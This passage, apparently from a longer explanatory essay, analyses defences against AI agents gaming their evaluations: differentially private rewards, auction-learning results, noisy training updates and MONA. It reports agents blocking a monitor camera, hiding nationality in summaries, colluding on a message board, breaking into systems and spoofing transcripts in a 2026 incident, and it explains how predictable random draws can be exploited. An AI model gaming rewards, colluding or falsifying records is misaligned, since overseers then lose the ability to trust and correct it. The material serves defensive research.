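Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the exact limit. They proved that the worst case is a series of independent random flips, even if the agent chooses each manipulation in the light of all earlier results. With ε = 0.01, faking every result raises the expected number of passes from 497.5 to 502.5, while chance alone typically moves that number by about 16. The fakes therefore change the probability of release by at most 0.13. The table gives the largest possible gain as a share of B:

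| Evaluations | Basic rule | Advanced rule | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The exact limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of evaluations until it approaches 1. To keep the gain below 0.05B over 1,000 evaluations, the overseer would need an ε of about 0.004. At a 50% pass rate, a learner would then need about 250,000 times as many verdicts as it would without noise.

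A designer who knows more about a procedure than its ε can sometimes prove a smaller total. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes such results for procedures that also limit the absolute change in any outcome's probability. These results could suit random audits, where a given answer usually goes unchecked but strongly affects the outcome when it is checked.

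### When one manipulation affects later verdicts

The composition rules assume that the agent's influence on every verdict is small. An overseer that learns from what it sees can break this assumption, for example by setting the pass mark according to recent scores, keeping notes on earlier cases, or retraining its reward model on the agent's answers.

*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) gives an example from repeated sales. A seller offers one copy of a good each day, starting at a price of 0.5 and then charging whatever price would have earned the most from past bids. On any single day a buyer has no reason to lie, because the price doesn't depend on that day's bid. But a buyer who plans to return can bid low to bring down later prices, and if everyone does so, the price may fall almost to zero. Pai and Roth note that combining truthful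 mechanisms can destroy their truthfulness, whereas combining differentially private ones weakens the privacy guarantee predictably.

A pass mark that follows recent scores would give an AI the same opportunity. The AI could do poor work until the mark fell and then pass easily.

An overseer's notes are a more direct target. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) studied company assistants that store past conversations and look them up when answering new questions. One false entry planted in the memory made the assistant repeat the falsehood in 93% to 100% of trials. Sharma's defence retrieves the 20 most relevant entries, draws five of them at random and has the model answer using those. It repeats this five times and takes the majority answer. With this defence, the planted entry succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials, within the proven limit of 10.4%.

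That limit rises quickly with the number of planted entries. By Sharma's formula, it is 40% for two and 68% for three. Sharma also uses digital signatures to keep outsiders from writing to the memory, but this wouldn't stop an agent whose answers the overseer routinely stores.

### Limiting a bidder's influence on future prices

Huang, Liu and Wang protect the seller by making lies costly to the bidder and nearly useless for influencing later prices. Each day, the seller charges a random price with a small probability α, which makes lying costly, as in Nissim and colleagues' lottery. Otherwise, the seller charges the price that looks best according to noisy totals of past bids.

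A method called tree aggregation lets the seller add fairly little noise. If the seller added up all past bids again every day, one bid would enter every later total. The seller instead keeps totals for blocks of days and combines them. The total for the first 14 days, for example, is the sum of the blocks for days 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. Over a million days, each bid enters only about 20 blocks, so the seller needs far less noise to hide it.

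In their proof, a bid more than 2α away from the true value loses at least α³/2 on the day. If no buyer comes on more than τ days, the later gain is less than 2ετ. Honest bidding to within 2α therefore follows if

ε = α³ / (4τ)

If each buyer comes at most ten times, keeping bids within 0.2 of the buyers' true values requires ε = 0.000025. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the seller then needs about 100,000 days to keep the revenue lost per day to around a tenth of the highest possible price.

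Differential privacy alone is not enough for this proof because it compares two lists of bids that differ in one place. A changed bid today changes tomorrow's price, which changes tomorrow's bid, and soon the lists differ in many places. Huang, Liu and Wang avoid this problem by showing that the seller's noisy totals at the end of each day are private. Later events depend on that day's bid only through those totals, so the same guarantee covers them. The argument works only if other buyers can't see what happened that day and react to it.

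Abernethy, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees*, extend the idea to auctions with several bidders, where the seller learns how much different types of bidder tend to value the goods. If no bidder takes part in more than k rounds and nobody's valuation exceeds h, lying can gain a bidder at most

k · h · ε · (2 + 1/T)

over all T rounds, as long as the others are honest. With k = 10, h = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.2. The privacy noise reduces average revenue per round by an amount of order 1/(Tε). The seller's ordinary sampling error is of order 1/√T, so over a million rounds the noise is no more than a comparable source of loss if ε is at least 0.001.

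The seller applies each auction's rules exactly and adds noise only to the information carried from one round to the next. An overseer could similarly give precise verdicts on current answers and add noise only to what it learns from them. The analogy is imperfect, because a bidder gains nothing by lying in any one of these auctions considered alone, whereas a hard pass mark rewards gaming even in a single evaluation.

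### Why patience matters

These guarantees require that no bidder take part too often. Huang, Liu and Wang can instead assume that bidders discount future gains. If each round of waiting multiplies a reward's value by γ, all future rewards together are worth at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest one, and this factor replaces τ in the formula. They cite an earlier proof by Amin and colleagues that no seller can guarantee a useful result against a bidder who comes every day and doesn't discount, because such a bidder can behave forever like someone who values the good less.

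Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, use discounting without adding any noise. Their learner, which could be a seller or a security service, waits D rounds before reacting to anything the agent does. By then the agent cares little about the reaction. To keep the agent from giving up more than ε of its immediate payoff (ε here is an amount of payoff, not a privacy parameter), the learner needs a delay of

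D = T_γ · ln(T_γ / ε), where T_γ = 1/(1 − γ)

For ε = 0.01, the delay is 70 rounds when γ = 0.9, 922 when γ = 0.99 and 11,513 when γ = 0.999. It grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

Waiting slows the learner down. The simplest implementation runs D copies of the learning method in turn, which can multiply the total loss by D. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this loss by collecting feedback in batches. For a seller who doesn't know the demand for a good, the loss over T rounds is then of order √T + T_γ, ignoring logarithmic factors. A developer does something similar by freezing the reward model and the pass mark for a whole training run and updating them only afterwards.

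It isn't obvious what γ should be for an AI. In reinforcement learning on separate tasks, a reward in one episode doesn't reinforce a sacrifice made in an earlier one, so γ between episodes is effectively zero in training. An agent would make such a sacrifice only if it had come to care about later rewards for some other reason. Within a long episode, however, developers often use γ = 1, and the agent is present at every step. The auction results give no protection in that case.

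Discounting is not always necessary when the roles are reversed. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) studies bidders who learn and an auctioneer who tries to exploit them by changing the minimum price over time. With suitable learning methods, the bidders can ensure that the auctioneer earns no more per round on average than from the best one-off auction. Whether an overseer could learn in a similarly robust way is an open question.

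### Limiting one episode's effect on the trained model

An agent might also try to influence its own training, for example by behaving unusually in one episode so that later versions of the model turn out differently. A developer can limit this by clipping the training updates and adding noise to them. Let gᵢ be the update that episode i alone would produce. The developer shortens any gᵢ longer than C to length C, adds up the results, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by the number of episodes n:

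update = (1/n) · [Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise]

Replacing one episode with another moves the sum by at most 2C. If the developer uses each episode for one update, the probability of any property of the final model then changes by at most

2Φ(1/σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 10, this is 0.08. If the same episode contributes to four updates, it is 0.16.

The limit also covers an episode's indirect effects. A changed update produces a slightly different model, which generates different episodes later on, but the original episode affects these only through the noisy update, just as later prices in the auction are affected only through the noisy totals. If the episode leaves files that later episodes can read, it can also influence them through those files, and the guarantee no longer covers its full effect. With GRPO, the natural unit is a whole group of answers, because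 the reward for one answer changes the advantages of all the others.

Noisy updates do very little against gaming that the model repeats often. Suppose the model games 25 of the 256 episodes in every batch, and each of those episodes pushes it in the same direction by the maximum length, C. The total push in that direction is 25C per update, while the noise is typically 10C. After 100 updates, the push adds up to 2,500C but the noise only to about 100C. Ordinary reward gaming is repeated in this way, so noisy updates are better suited to stopping rare, deliberate attempts to influence training.

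The noise is also a bigger problem for large models, because the developer adds it to every coordinate. With a billion parameters and σ = 10, the noise vector is about 316,000C long, whereas 256 episodes can contribute at most 256C. Much of the noise may fall in directions that hardly affect behaviour, but the developer would probably still need to use far larger batches or train only a small part of the model.

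### Optimising one step at a time

Another remedy removes the incentive to plan ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the observation that some gaming takes several steps, none of which would be enough by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours such plans because it gives an early step credit for rewards that come later. Under MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), training chooses each action a in situation s to maximise only

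r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what happens. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings:

| Task | What ordinary training led to | Result with MONA |
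|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass | Lower measured reward, but better programs according to separate tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries whose tone secretly conveyed nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole in a small grid world, watched by a camera | Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes | One box, with the camera left alone |

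The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and both training methods received the same rewards at each step. In the loan task, the simulated data made nationality a perfect guide to the right decision. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and ordinary training led the model to avoid the penalty while still passing on the information. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the original data for a version of the grid world with a neural network. The agent gamed its reward 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

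The approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the outcome as approval, the summaries again conveyed nationality through their tone. The agent had learned to coordinate with the frozen model instead of its later self.

MONA doesn't help against gaming that takes a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still have written code that just returned the expected answers. Smoothing might complement MONA here. Since a MONA agent gains nothing from later rewards, smoothing's limit on the gain applies to each step separately, and describing the agent's incentives doesn't require the composition rules. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that has acquired long-term aims in some other way could still pursue them.

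The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as good in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts at the time. They considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

A good source of approval may also be hard to build. Heath replaced the exact approval in the grid world with a learned model of it. The best run showed no gaming, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. The agent may have had too little training, since the runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The runs were also too short to show whether gaming would return with more training.

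### Predicting the draw and learning the rule

Every guarantee based on random verdicts assumes that the agent can't predict or control the randomness. Kairouz and colleagues also require the random draws to be independent from one evaluation to the next.

In the example with 100 checks, a program that honestly passes 66 has a 0.31 chance of reward, and faking five results raises this to 0.55. The overseer could apply the rule by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and granting the reward if the number is below the program's chance. An agent that knows the number beforehand will fake results only when it lies between 0.31 and 0.55. Each set of fakes then gains a full reward instead of 0.24 on average, so a penalty that would have deterred the agent may no longer be enough. Random audits fail in the same way if the agent knows which answers the overseer will check.

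Repeated attempts are a simpler problem. A program that passes 55 checks has a 5% chance of reward, but if the agent can resubmit it 60 times with a fresh draw each time, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. The overseer should therefore make one secret draw per task and use it for all resubmissions.

Noise slows an agent that tries to learn the grading rule from verdicts. With ε = 0.2, as in this example, an agent needs at least about 270 verdicts to judge with 95% accuracy whether a particular check was fooled. But a training run with 256 answers per step produces that many in two steps. The agent might also learn how the grader works without using verdicts.

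The incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, suggests that some agents will put great effort into gaming an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had shared an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive was to understand how the evaluation scored them. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents found a general way to cheat on the tasks within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

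The agents' evaluation did not use smoothed rewards, so the incident does not test smoothing, but it casts doubt on two assumptions behind the guarantees. First, agents that share what they learn have to count as one agent with all of their evaluations combined, which makes the total ε much larger. Second, the proof by Huang, Liu and Wang requires that participants not see each other's results, and a shared message board lets them see those results. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so an overseer that audits agents by reading their transcripts may be relying on false records.

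### Does training produce agents that seek reward?

An agent that tries to work out what each overseer rewards threatens these guarantees more than one that has only picked up a few tricks. The two are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. If a model adopts a programming style after learning that its grader likes it, the model may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that the user likes that style too.

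Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate these explanations by using artificial documents to train the model to believe that the grader rewards one behavior and the users or developers want another. They then observe which behavior it chooses. They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader supposedly rewarded.

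This evidence comes from only one run. But if training makes the reward drive more of the agent's behaviour (a higher λ in Wang and Huang's model), a smoothed reward that worked well at the start may have little effect on the agent's priorities by the end.

Varying the overseer might make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a developer trains a model with ten overseers, each with a different loophole, and picks one for each episode with equal probability. A trick that fools only one overseer is useful in a tenth of the episodes, while the habit of working out what the current overseer rewards can be useful in all of them. Training could therefore teach the model to study every new overseer it meets, even though each trick works less often.
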